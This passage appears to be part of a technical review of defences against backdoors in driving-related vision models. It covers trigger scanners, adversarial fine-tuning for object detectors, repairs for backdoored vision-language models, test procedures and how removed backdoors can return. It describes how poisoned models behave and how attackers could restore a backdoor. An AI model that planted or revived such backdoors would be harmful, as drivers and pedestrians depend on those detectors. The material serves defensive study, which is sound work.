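ODSCAN, which came out of the TrojAI programme, extends trigger reconstruction to detectors. For each pair of a victim class and a target class, it searches for a patch that makes the detector classify objects of the victim class as the target class. It restricts the patch to polygons because some detector backdoors respond only to a precise shape. COCO, a common data set with 80 classes, has 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs, so ODSCAN first narrows them down. Reese and colleagues evaluated it on 594 detectors, 290 of them with a backdoor, and report high accuracy and a scanning time of a few hundred seconds per model.

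ODSCAN did far worse on backdoors with no particular victim or target class. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, tested it on detectors with backdoors that hide all objects, create false detections everywhere or assign every object to one class, and it classified all of these detectors as clean. It also failed because it searched for single-colour patches, while some of the triggers had a pattern such as a chessboard.

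Their own scanner, DistScan, doesn't look for a trigger. It runs the detector on clean pictures, counts how often each class appears among the candidates before NMS, and compares these shares with the classes' shares in the training data. Poisoning seems to shift the candidates towards or away from certain classes even when no trigger is present. The measure of the shift is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

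½ Σ p · ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q · ln(q/m)

where p is a class's share in the training data, q its share among the candidates, and m the average of the two. Take three classes with training shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent. A detector whose candidates split 48, 31 and 21 percent has a divergence of about 0.0002. If they split 35, 25 and 40 percent, it is about 0.025, more than a hundred times as large.

DistScan classified 97 percent of the detectors correctly on average. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the threshold was chosen to maximize accuracy on those same detectors. In a wider test with more attacks and designs, a backdoored detector got a higher score than a clean one 87 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ODSCAN. DistScan's accuracy also depends on its settings. It ignores candidates with a score below 0.0005, and raising this limit to 0.001 lowered its accuracy on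 one design from 95 to 68 percent, where guessing would give 50.

A defender using DistScan needs the class frequencies of the training data, which a supplier might provide without releasing the images. But DistScan doesn't produce a trigger to retrain against.

### What fine-tuning and pruning do to detectors

Plain fine-tuning has done badly on detectors. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) fine-tuned a detector with a disappearance backdoor on a tenth of the clean test pictures, and mAP on pictures with the trigger stayed below 15 percent. In *Detector Collapse* (2024), which studies scene-wide backdoors, mAP on such pictures stayed below 13 percent after fine-tuning. Pruning didn't restore mAP in either study, and in the first it made the result worse. *Detector Collapse* attributes this to the backdoor and ordinary detection sharing neurons.

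*Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) describes a repair for two-stage detectors, in which one module proposes regions and another classifies them. The repair uses inconsistencies between the two modules, and it beat plain fine-tuning on all four designs tested. But according to Dunnett and colleagues, it needs pictures with the trigger as well as clean ones, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use it. Their own method needs only the detector and a few clean pictures with correct boxes and labels.

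### Searching inside one object's box

The method is a form of adversarial fine-tuning. For each clean picture, the defender picks one object and looks for a small change to the pixels inside its box:

x′ = x + M · δ, with no entry of δ larger than ε

The mask M is 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere, and pixel values are clipped to the valid range. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314. The search takes 30 small steps. Confining the change to the box suits backdoors whose trigger sits on the object, and it prevents the search from fooling the detector by altering the surroundings.

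At each step, the search considers only the candidate predictions that belong to the chosen object. In a classifier, the search would raise the loss. A detector's loss also measures how well the boxes fit, and raising it could shift a box by a few pixels without imitating any backdoor. The simpler of the two searches therefore raises only the classification part of the loss.

The other search, soft-branch minimisation, aims directly at the two things that the backdoor might do. For a matched prediction, let s_true be the score of the correct class, s_other the highest score of any wrong class, and s_max the highest score overall. The two losses are

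misclassify = softplus(τ − s_other)
vanish = softplus(s_max − τ)

where softplus(t) = ln(1 + e^t) is a smooth function that grows with t. The first loss falls as a wrong class rises towards and past the threshold. The second falls as all the scores drop. The search minimises a weighted sum of them, and the weights are proportional to e^(−misclassify) and e^(−vanish), so the goal that is closer to success counts for more. The idea is that a backdoor makes one of the goals unusually easy to reach and the search drifts towards it.

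For a stop sign with s_true = 0.9, s_other = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, the misclassify loss is 0.80 and the vanish loss is 1.04, which gives weights of 56 and 44 percent. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the weight on misclassification always stays between 43 and 67 percent at this threshold, so the search optimizes a mixture of both goals. The paper describes the weighting as nearly all-or-nothing when one loss is much smaller than the other, but the losses here never differ enough for that to happen.

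The misclassification branch has one more term, the entropy of the wrong classes' shares, which penalises spreading the wrong scores over many classes. The entropy is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when three wrong classes score equally and zero when a single wrong class has the whole share. A real backdoor of this kind pushes predictions towards one class, so the term makes the imitation more faithful.

The defender also has to choose which object to perturb. They can pick one at random, or consider only objects that the detector already finds cleanly and prefer those with high confidence. It is easy to make the detector miss a distant, half-hidden sign with or without a backdoor, so perturbing that sign reveals little about the backdoor.

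### A repair loss for the same object

The network then trains on the original and the perturbed picture with the ordinary detection loss. This loss sums the errors of all candidates in the picture, most of which are background or other objects, so the correction for the one perturbed sign can be a small part of the training step. For example, if the gradient from the other candidates is four times as long as the gradient from the sign and at right angles to it, the combined step points about 76 degrees away from the direction that would help the sign most.

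Dunnett and colleagues therefore add a loss that covers only the predictions matched to the perturbed object:

repair loss = softplus(τ − s_true) + softplus(s_other − τ)

The first term raises the correct class above the threshold, which counters both attacks. The second keeps every wrong class below it. Without the second term, the detector could restore the "stop" box and still report a "speed limit" on the same sign. If the perturbed stop sign has a score of 0.2 for "stop" and 0.6 for "speed limit", the repair loss is 1.60 at τ = 0.3. The loss falls to 1.01 when the scores reach 0.9 and 0.05. The method averages this loss over the matched predictions and adds it to the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.01 or 0.1, depending on the detector.

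Training only the detection head worked at least as well as training the whole network, and much better for YOLOv5. For the convolutional detectors, YOLOv5 and FCOS, the search for perturbations worked best when it attacked the original compromised network throughout the repair. When it attacked the partly repaired network instead, the perturbations drifted away from the backdoor and the repair lost its early gains. For DINO, a transformer-based detector, attacking the partly repaired network worked better.

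DINO also needed a different rule for matching predictions to the object. Its usual rule uses class scores, so the set of matched predictions changes as the search alters those scores. Matching by overlap alone solved this.

The search takes most of the computing time. On one H100 GPU, a batch of eight pictures took 2 to 5 seconds with soft-branch minimisation and selected objects. At that rate, 30 passes over 100 pictures would take roughly 13 to 32 minutes.

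### How well the repair works

The main tests used two data sets. One is the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), with 100 clean pictures for the repair and labels for broad groups of signs instead of individual types. The other is Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, with 500 clean pictures. These are the medians over the detectors, attacks and random selections of clean pictures:

| Repair | Signs: mAP ratio | Signs: TDR | Signs: ASR | VOC: mAP ratio | VOC: TDR | VOC: ASR |
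|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.053 | 0.359 | 0.722 | 0.981 | 0.098 | 0.945 |
| Fine-pruning | 1.066 | 0.348 | 0.747 | 0.972 | 0.092 | 0.947 |
| FT-SAM | 0.931 | 0.427 | 0.653 | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.948 |
| Raising the loss, random objects, repair loss | 0.994 | 0.916 | 0.072 | 0.982 | 0.630 | 0.239 |
| Raising the loss, selected objects, repair loss | 0.950 | 0.912 | 0.059 | 0.953 | 0.565 | 0.254 |
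| Soft-branch, selected objects, no repair loss | 0.980 | 0.892 | 0.183 | 0.969 | 0.711 | 0.490 |
| Soft-branch, selected objects, repair loss | 0.905 | 0.861 | 0.037 | 0.900 | 0.676 | 0.163 |

The older methods left most backdoors working, and on Pascal VOC they had almost no effect. All versions of the new method did far better. Dunnett and colleagues recommend the version in the last row, which has the lowest ASR on both data sets but loses up to a tenth of the detector's clean mAP.

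For traffic signs, the recommendation is debatable. Raising the loss on random objects leaves an ASR of 0.072 instead of 0.037, but the detector then finds more of the signs with the trigger and loses almost no clean mAP. The better argument for the soft-branch search is that it needs less data. With only 25 clean sign pictures, it had an ASR of 0.108 and a TDR of 0.869, compared with 0.433 and 0.660 for raising the loss on selected objects.

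On Pascal VOC, even the best repair left a third of the objects with a trigger undetected or misclassified. Repair was harder on COCO, where the detectors were already weaker, although the median attack success rate stayed below 0.33. A weak detector makes mistakes unrelated to the backdoor, and the search finds those first.

### Objects that still vanish

The low median for traffic signs hides a serious weakness. Two of the three attacks in the test cause misclassification and only one causes disappearance, so the median mostly reflects misclassification. The TDR covers misclassification alone. Here are the median ASRs for disappearance, with and without the repair loss:

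| Search | Signs, without | Signs, with | VOC, without | VOC, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-branch, selected objects | 0.138 | 0.251 | 0.364 | 0.379 |
| Soft-branch, random objects | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.379 | 0.404 |
| Raising the loss, selected objects | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.367 | 0.385 |
| Raising the loss, random objects | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.387 | 0.378 |

The repair loss made disappearance attacks more successful in seven of the eight comparisons. With the recommended version, the detector missed a quarter of the traffic signs with the trigger, compared with 14 percent without the repair loss. But the loss helped against misclassification attacks, reducing their success rate on signs from 23.9 to 1.4 percent.

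One likely reason is the drop in clean mAP. A detector that has become worse at finding signs will also miss more signs with a trigger, and the measure counts each miss as a successful attack. Dunnett and colleagues give this explanation for FCOS in a separate test of the loss's weight.

They still recommend the repair loss because the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. With that loss, the detector had an attack success rate of 0.020 for misclassification and 0.100 for disappearance. The recommendation is reasonable if both errors are equally bad, but raising the loss on random objects looks like the better choice for a carmaker that worries more about the detector missing a stop sign than misclassifying it.

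### Real signs and missing attacks

The repair also worked on photographs of real objects with physical triggers. Detectors repaired on the traffic-sign data had a similar median TDR on these photographs, but their worst results were worse, perhaps because of differences in lighting, viewing angle and print quality. On five kinds of artificial trigger, the ASR for disappearance stayed below 0.5 but varied more than the ASR for misclassification.

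The method assumes that the backdoor affects the object carrying the trigger. The tests therefore leave out attacks that make the detector report objects on empty background, and the method cannot imitate these attacks because it perturbs only real objects. Such an attack could make a car brake hard on a motorway for a pedestrian who isn't there. Scene-wide attacks are outside the method's scope for the same reason. A trigger on the road or a lamp post that makes the detector miss a car some distance away would also lie outside the perturbed box.

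To test disappearance, the group used only BadDet+, an attack it had developed itself. It chose BadDet+ because, in its earlier experiments, older attacks failed to hide objects reliably even with extreme amounts of poisoned data. The choice is sensible, but it limits the evidence on disappearance to one way of planting the backdoor.

The settings are another reason for caution. The weight of the repair loss, the size of the perturbation and the choice of which network to attack all came from experiments that measured the ASR with the real trigger, and a defender can't tune these values without it. The tuning matters, because a perturbation limit four times as large gave worse results for two of the three detectors.

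### Lane finders and street scenes

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that Neural Cleanse cannot work on lane finders because they have no classes. Fine-pruning can run on them, but it failed to remove the backdoor.

Later tests of simple repairs had the same outcome. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024), fine-tuning on clean images lowered the attack success rate by 3.45 percent after 25 passes through the data and 7.41 percent after 50. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, 50 passes lowered it from 74.19 to 63.68 percent. Both studies used LaneATT, a common lane finder.

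Pruning suppressed the backdoor only when it also removed most of the lane finder's accuracy. In the second study, removing 50 of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer left the attack success rate at 73.67 percent. Removing 400 lowered it to 15.87 percent, but accuracy on clean images fell from 74.20 to 21.19 percent.

Adversarial fine-tuning doesn't strictly need classes. The defender could search for small changes to the image that move the predicted lane sideways, then train the network to keep the prediction in place. Nobody seems to have published a test of this. As with detectors, the search might find ordinary weaknesses before the backdoor, such as trouble with faded markings.

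The results are more mixed for segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel. *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) fine-tuned networks on 15 percent of the clean training images from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. This almost removed the simplest of three backdoors, but the attack success rate of the other two fell by only about 0.6 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Segmentation at least has classes, so a defender can look for a target class, but the trigger may lie far from the pixels whose predicted class it changes.

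### Planners and the unknown objective

A planner takes a map, a starting point and a goal, and returns a path. *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2024) studies four kinds of backdoor in robot planners. When the map had a small mark on it, the planner trapped the robot in a region, sent it to the wrong place, made it visit one of two pairs of places, or made it waste energy by going back and forth.

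They used clean maps and paths to fine-tune planners that contained the third of these backdoors. Afterwards, the trigger still produced the attacker's behaviour in 85 to 92 percent of cases. Without the trigger, the planners' paths became slightly shorter, so they did not reveal that the backdoor remained.

They also tried trigger reconstruction. The stamping formula is the same as for pictures, applied to the map, and the search looks for the mark that maximises

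φ(path planned on the stamped map)

where φ measures how well a path achieves the attacker's objective. It is positive if, say, the robot stays inside a given region between steps 7 and 20. With the right φ, the search recovered a clear pattern close to the real trigger. With the wrong one, it didn't, even though the planner had a backdoor. It found no clear pattern in clean planners either, so an unsuccessful search can't distinguish a clean planner from a wrong guess.

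A defender can search all 43 target classes of a sign classifier, but a planner has far more possible objectives. If a 10 × 10 metre map is divided into 100 squares and the attacker wants to trap the robot in one of them between any two of 20 time steps, there are 100 × 190 = 19,000 objectives. That count covers only one kind of behaviour and one size of region. Xiong and Jagannathan conclude that the search works only if the defender already knows the objective.

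In a car, some objectives matter more than others, so a defender could at least search for patterns that make the planner leave the road or hit an obstacle. That search would miss a backdoor that sends the car to the wrong address by a safe route. The study also doesn't test whether retraining on the patterns it finds would remove a backdoor, because it uses the search only to reject planners that have one.

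### Lidar and models that use language

Published work on lidar, lidar-camera fusion and driving models that combine vision with language seems to consist of attacks, with no repair designed for these systems. The attacks include *Mirage* (2026), *BadFusion* (2024), *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

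The closest evidence comes from general vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them. Developers often adapt such a model by training only the small part that connects the image network to the language network. If a backdoor entered during that step, the defender can compare the adapted weights with the public original. Someone who has downloaded a sign classifier usually can't make this comparison.

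In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tried plain fine-tuning on an image-captioning model. The results resemble those of FT-SAM on German signs. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR of a warping trigger and a blended-image trigger to zero but left that of a patch trigger at 99.36 percent. It also had no effect on two attacks designed for vision-language models.

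Their own repair finds the channels in the connecting part that react most strongly to small disturbances and resets them to their original values. This lowered the ASR of all six captioning attacks to below 2 percent in both models tested, with a small loss of caption quality. Resetting random channels cut the patch attack's ASR from 99.38 to 0.66 percent in one model but left it at 53.52 percent in the other, so the choice of channels did matter there.

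Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, remove the backdoor without retraining the suspect model. They briefly train a copy of the original weights on a few clean examples and compare its main directions of change with those of the suspect model. Most directions agree to within 30 degrees, but in each of six attacks one was more than 70 degrees off. The repair removes every direction beyond 50 degrees:

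W_repaired = W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

W contains the suspect weights, ΔW is their difference from the original weights, and the columns of D are the suspicious directions. Yang and colleagues report an attack success rate near zero after the repair, with little or no loss of performance on ordinary images.

Both methods could apply to a driving model that a supplier adapted from a public one, but the tests used captions and questions about everyday photographs. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the attacker wanted the model to output a fixed sentence that would not appear in a normal answer. When a driving model wrongly reports a clear road, it gives an answer that is correct for many other pictures, so the backdoor may share more of its directions with the ordinary task.

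## Testing whether the backdoor is gone

A defender who has repaired a downloaded sign classifier can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) without the trigger. They can test the same repair on similar networks with known backdoors, scan their own network and measure its accuracy. This evidence is indirect, so the defender can easily pass a network that still has its backdoor.

### The procedure

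These steps are for a sign classifier and a defender with a few thousand clean pictures.

1. Set the pass marks before repairing anything, such as the largest acceptable loss of accuracy in any class and the highest acceptable ASR for a known backdoor. Otherwise it is tempting to set them wherever the results happen to fall.
2. Split the clean pictures into one set for the repair, one for choosing settings and one for the final test, and keep all photographs of the same physical sign together. If the sets overlap, the final test partly measures what the network has memorised. The Audi and Twente study had this flaw, because it retrained on its test pictures.
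3. Train sister models, which are networks with the same design as the suspect one and similar training data. Leave some of them clean and plant backdoors of several kinds in the rest. A repair that has only ever faced yellow patches might fail on a colour filter.
4. Choose the settings of the repair with the second set of pictures and a few of the sister models, then freeze them. Adjusting them after seeing the main results would make the repair look better than it will be against an unknown trigger.
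5. Have someone who doesn't know the triggers repair the remaining sister models, and let the person who planted the backdoors measure the results. Knowledge of the trigger could otherwise influence the repair, for instance through the choice of when to stop.
6. Run the same repair on the clean sister models. The suspect network may never have had a backdoor, and a test on backdoored networks alone doesn't show what the repair does to a healthy one.
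7. Repeat everything with sister models trained from other random starting weights and with other selections of clean pictures, and record the worst result as well as the average. A single measurement can mislead, because the ASR sometimes swings widely during a repair, as it did in one of Arazzi and Nocera's tests.
8. Repair the suspect network with the frozen settings and scan it with a method that the repair didn't use. A network retrained on the patterns from one scanner will tend to pass that scanner even if the real trigger still works.
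9. Measure the accuracy on the final test pictures once. If the defender looks at the result, adjusts the repair and measures again, these pictures have become another set for choosing settings.

The 2,000 clean pictures may not be enough to train sister models, but the defender can add public pictures of signs. Alternatively, the defender could copy the suspect network and briefly train each copy on patched pictures to plant a known backdoor. The copies would resemble the suspect network very closely, but a backdoor added in a few minutes may be easier to remove than one that was present throughout training.

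The sister models are most useful for choosing the repair's settings. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues point out in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) that a defender can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) and so can tune a repair only to preserve accuracy. The settings that change the network least usually preserve accuracy best, but they may leave the backdoor in place. Images set aside for tuning also can't be used for the repair.

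### Which backdoors to plant, and which scanner to use

Testing with one or two planted backdoors isn't enough, as Iwahana and colleagues' results for reconstructive neuron pruning show. This method looks for backdoor neurons by making the network unlearn clean pictures. On German traffic signs, it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to zero for four of six triggers and to 2.96 percent for a fifth, a stamped sunflower. The ASR for the sixth, a faint cartoon blended into the picture, was still 83.75 percent. Without that trigger, the average ASR would have been 0.6 percent.

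Tests should also vary the share of poisoned training pictures, because more poison doesn't always make a backdoor harder to remove. *BackdoorBench* found that plain fine-tuning and related repairs often did worst at medium shares. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a network trained with 5 percent poisoned pictures classified 99 percent of the clean fine-tuning pictures correctly before the repair, compared with 92 percent for a network trained with 10 percent. The second network made more errors on these pictures, so fine-tuning changed it more and disturbed the backdoor.

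The scanner for the eighth step first needs testing on clean sister models, because its cut-off may not suit the network. For example, Iwahana and colleagues used a cut-off of two standard deviations, which raised no false alarms in their clean networks for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. In their clean TinyImageNet network, the most extreme class was 2.45 standard deviations below the average, which would have raised a false alarm at that cut-off, and they used 3.5 instead.

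### Has the right answer come back?

A low ASR shows that the trigger no longer produces the target class. It doesn't show that the network can read the sign. Suppose a tester puts the trigger on 1,000 signs, none of them stop signs, and compares two repairs (the numbers are invented):

| Network | Output "stop" | Correct sign | Some other wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 960 | 35 | 5 |
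| After repair A | 20 | 950 | 30 |
| After repair B | 20 | 550 | 430 |

Both repairs have an attack success rate (ASR) of 2 percent, but after repair B a sticker still makes the network misread 45 percent of signs. The tester therefore also needs to measure accuracy on triggered pictures, the classifier's counterpart to a detector's true detection rate. *BackdoorBench* calls it robust accuracy, and Dunnett and colleagues call it recovery accuracy. Of the works they surveyed, only the one that introduced Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) reported it.

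Dunnett and colleagues turn it into a recovery difference ratio:

(clean accuracy before the repair − accuracy on triggered pictures after it) / clean accuracy before the repair

A ratio of zero means the network classifies triggered signs as accurately as it once classified ordinary ones. If its accuracy on ordinary signs was 97 percent, the ratio is 0.02 for repair A and 0.43 for repair B.

The tester should leave pictures of the target class out of the attack success rate (ASR). If the target class is "stop", a perfectly repaired network still outputs "stop" for a stop sign with a sticker, and counting that as a successful attack keeps the ASR above zero. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, report an ASR of 10 percent for face recognisers without any backdoor. Their test had ten people, so the 10 percent probably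 came from photographs of the target person.

The test should still include pictures of the target class with the sticker, counted separately. If retraining taught the network that a sticker rules out "stop", neither the ASR nor the ordinary clean accuracy would reveal it.

### The defence effectiveness rating

The combined score by which Iwahana and colleagues rank repairs is the defence effectiveness rating (DER). Many papers use it, and *BackdoorBench* takes it from Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, the paper that introduced FT-SAM. With ASR and accuracy as fractions between 0 and 1, the full formula is

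DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1) / 2

In the comparison by Dhonthi and colleagues, strategic retraining lowered the ASR from 96.45 to 5.38 percent and accuracy from 97.27 to 95.77 percent, which gives

(0.9107 − 0.0150 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.948

The Neural Cleanse recipe lowered the ASR to 19.18 percent and accuracy to 94.25 percent:

(0.7727 − 0.0302 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.871

Because of the two maxima, the DER ignores any rise in ASR or accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 test by Zhu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse raised the ASR slightly, from 98.35 to 98.98 percent, and still got 0.50, the score of a repair that changes nothing. In another, it lowered the ASR to 0.90 percent and got a seemingly good DER of 0.79, even though accuracy fell from 91.82 to 57.22 percent.

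Averages over several attacks obscure even more. In the same tests, plain fine-tuning averaged a DER of 0.78, but its ASR ranged from about 1 percent for a slight warp to 94 percent for a low-frequency pattern.

The larger problem for a car is that DER gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of accuracy. Suppose a network has an ASR of 96.45 percent. One repair removes the backdoor completely but lowers accuracy by 3 points. Another leaves an ASR of 5 percent and lowers accuracy by half a point. The first has the higher DER, 0.967 against 0.955. If the car then reads 10,000 signs, one of which has the trigger, the first repair adds about 300 misread signs. The second adds about 50, plus a 5 percent chance of one successful attack. The first repair is therefore better only if a successful attack is more than 5,000 times as harmful as an ordinary misreading.

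There is a case for equal weighting, since most misread signs are harmless, whereas an attacker can choose the junction where a missed stop sign does the most damage. But the right weights depend on how common and how dangerous attacks are, and a fixed formula can't account for either. The DER also doesn't measure whether the network has gone back to classifying triggered pictures correctly. *BackdoorBench* offers a second score for this, the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in accuracy on triggered pictures. This score also weights its two terms equally, so a carmaker is better off reading the separate numbers.

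### What zero failures prove

Suppose that the planted trigger fools a repaired sister model on none of n test pictures. Its true failure rate p could still be above zero. If the pictures are independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

For the German benchmark's 12,630 test pictures, the bound is 3 / 12,630 ≈ 0.024 percent, or about one failure in 4,200 pictures. Leaving out the real stop signs makes n slightly smaller. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

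The pictures aren't independent, though. With 30 photographs of each physical sign, the 12,630 pictures show only about 421 signs. If the trigger fails on one photograph of a sign, it will probably fail on the next, taken a moment later. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of pictures per sign and ρ is the correlation between results for the same sign. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for triggers on these pictures, but the formula gives the range:

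| Correlation within a sign | Effective trials | Upper bound on the failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, all pictures independent | 12,630 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 815 | 0.37 |
| 1, all pictures of a sign agree | 421 | 0.71 |

The weakest of these bounds is 30 times the strongest. Photographs of new signs would improve the weakest bound, but more photographs of the same signs would barely help.

All the trials also use the same trigger. If the tester stamps pictures with a yellow patch, the bound applies only to that patch, in that network, stamped in that way, however many pictures the tester uses. To learn about triggers in general, the tester has to count backdoors instead of pictures. If the repair removes all ten backdoors planted in a blind test, the upper bound on the share it would miss is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26 percent. To get the bound below 5 percent, the repair has to remove 59 backdoors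 without a miss.

Even that assumes that the planted backdoors are a random sample of those real attackers use, when they are drawn from published attack methods, and an attacker who knows the repair will choose a backdoor it handles badly. Only formal verification, which tries to prove a property for every input within set limits, aims to cover untested triggers.

### Two large comparisons

No carmaker has published a test like the one above, but two research groups have run much of it at scale, and both included the German signs.

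| | *BackdoorBench* | Dunnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 16 defences, some of which act during training | 16 repairs of finished networks |
| Attacks | 12 | 8 |
| Data sets | 4 | 3 |
| Network designs | 4 | 4 |
| Share of poisoned pictures (%) | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5, 10 | 1, 5, 10 |
| Clean pictures for fine-tuning | 5 percent of the training data | 2, 10 or 100 per class |
| Total number of runs | 11,492 | 122,236 |

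*BackdoorBench* reports the more encouraging results of the two. With 5 percent of the pictures poisoned and one network design, most defences lowered the attack success rate (ASR) without a large loss of accuracy. Most worked well against a stamped patch, but the backdoor was hard to remove on all four data sets when the trigger was blended into the whole picture.

On CIFAR-10 and the German signs, the ASR and the accuracy on triggered pictures added up to nearly 100 percent for most combinations, so the pictures no longer assigned to the target class were mostly classified correctly. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the sum was usually well below that. *BackdoorBench* attributes this to the larger number of classes, but a simpler reason is that the network was only 71 percent accurate on clean pictures from CIFAR-100 and 58 percent on those from Tiny ImageNet. A repair can hardly make it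 classify triggered pictures more accurately than clean ones.

The recovery difference ratio corrects for this by dividing by clean accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues still found that, for most methods, models recovered the correct label less often on German traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, and least often on Tiny ImageNet.

They used fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning, both tested as backdoor defences in 2018, as baselines. Their main result is that none of the newer pruning methods improved on the median results of fine-pruning, and only two of the fine-tuning methods, FT-SAM and SAU, beat plain fine-tuning. Both had a low median attack success rate (ASR), and their ASR varied less from case to case. However, they reduced accuracy more, and how well they restored the right answer varied a lot.

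The study came closer to a defender's situation than most because it mostly used each method's default or published settings instead of tuning them against the trigger, and it repeated every experiment with ten random selections of clean pictures. With only two pictures per class, or 86 German traffic signs in total, the fine-tuning methods generally lost much more accuracy than with 100 per class, though SAU lost less than the others. Accuracy hardly changed for most pruning methods.

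For most methods, triggers that vary from picture to picture were easier to remove than fixed ones, which fits the results on German signs from Iwahana and colleagues. The results for FT-SAM are less consistent. It was among the steadiest methods against stamped patches in tests by Dunnett and colleagues, but in those by Iwahana and colleagues the stamped sunflower still had an ASR of 100 percent after FT-SAM was applied. The two studies used different triggers and training settings, and a median over hundreds of scenarios can be low even when a method fails completely in some of them. A defender has only one network, so a high ranking in these studies is a reason to try a method first, but it can't replace a test on sister models.

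### Backdoors that return

A network can pass all these tests and still be close to its backdoored state. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired networks to a very low ASR with five methods, then trained them slightly further on data with a few triggered pictures. The backdoor came back quickly in all of them. For adversarial neuron pruning and feature shift tuning (FST), two of the strongest methods, the average recovery was about 82 and 85 percent, respectively.

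Clean networks didn't pick up the backdoor from the same treatment, so the repaired ones must have retained something of it. Networks repaired with the real trigger and correct labels didn't pick it up either. Min and colleagues also report that an attacker can restore much of the backdoor's effect without changing the weights, by adding a computed disturbance to the picture that contains the trigger.

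To find out what the repairs had left behind, the researchers mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks in different proportions and measured each mixture's attack success rate (ASR). After an ordinary repair, the ASR was already above 20 percent in mixtures with somewhat more than half backdoored weights. After a repair with the real trigger, it stayed at or below 2 percent in those mixtures and rose only once the backdoored weights made up more than 80 percent. Ordinary repairs seem to stop at the first solution with a low ASR, which lies close to the backdoored network.

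Their remedy, path-aware minimisation, pushes the network further away. Each training step first moves the weights a short distance back towards the backdoored network, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the current weights. The training data are clean pictures plus pictures with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. These are the averages over the attacks, with 5 percent poisoned pictures and a ResNet-18 network:

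| Data set | ASR after the repair (%) | ASR after further tuning (%) | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | 7.5 | 4.9 |

These results are far better than those of the other methods, although the paper slightly overstates them. It reports an average ASR below 4.5 percent after further tuning on all three data sets and an accuracy loss of around 2 percent, but its Tiny ImageNet figures are higher than both. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues also used different step sizes for different attacks, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. They suggest choosing the largest step that keeps accuracy above a set limit. The tests included no traffic signs.

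For a carmaker, a backdoor is most likely to return through an ordinary update. If the pictures for new sign types come from the same source as the poisoned ones, a few of them may contain the trigger. The tester should therefore run a practice update, tuning the repaired sister models and the clean ones on the same slightly poisoned data and comparing their ASRs. If the repaired models have a much higher ASR, the repair has left part of the backdoor in place. The tester should also repeat the scans and accuracy tests on the real network after every update.

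### Stickers on real signs

Most of these tests stamp the trigger on a stored picture, always in the same place and at full strength. On the road, a sticker is a few blurred pixels at first and grows as the car approaches. It may be in shade or glare, or partly covered with dirt.

Changing a trigger's position or strength can stop it from activating the backdoor. *BackdoorBench* found that a backdoor trained on CIFAR-10 images with a patch at the top left still responded when the patch was at the top right, but not when it was at the bottom. Fainter versions of a blended trigger also tended to lose their effect. In the face-recognition study by Wenger and colleagues, with a quarter of the training images poisoned, sunglasses, face stickers and a bandana had attack success rates of 94 to 100 percent, while earrings reached only 58 to 85 percent. The networks relied mostly on the middle of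 the face and little on its edge.

The study used 3,205 photographs, taken indoors and outdoors, of ten volunteers with seven objects as triggers. It found that wearing the real object could set off a backdoor planted with digitally added pictures of it. Four established defences, including Neural Cleanse, performed poorly against these physical triggers. Passing a test with digital patches is therefore weak evidence that real objects will not set off the backdoor.

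Published results differ on how well backdoor attacks on object detectors work in the physical world. In *Dangerous Cloaking*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) used natural objects as triggers for a backdoor that hides things from four common detectors. They filmed 19 videos with about 11,800 frames and found the attack exceptionally robust to movement, distance, angle and lighting. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) states that existing attacks on detectors work well only in the digital world, and proposes a trigger that scales with the object. The triggers may explain the difference, since real objects filmed from many sides vary more during training than a digital stamp of fixed size. A paper from the 2024 Annual Computer Security Applications Conference, listed in the references of *CIS-BA* (2025), examines how credible such attacks are in the physical world.

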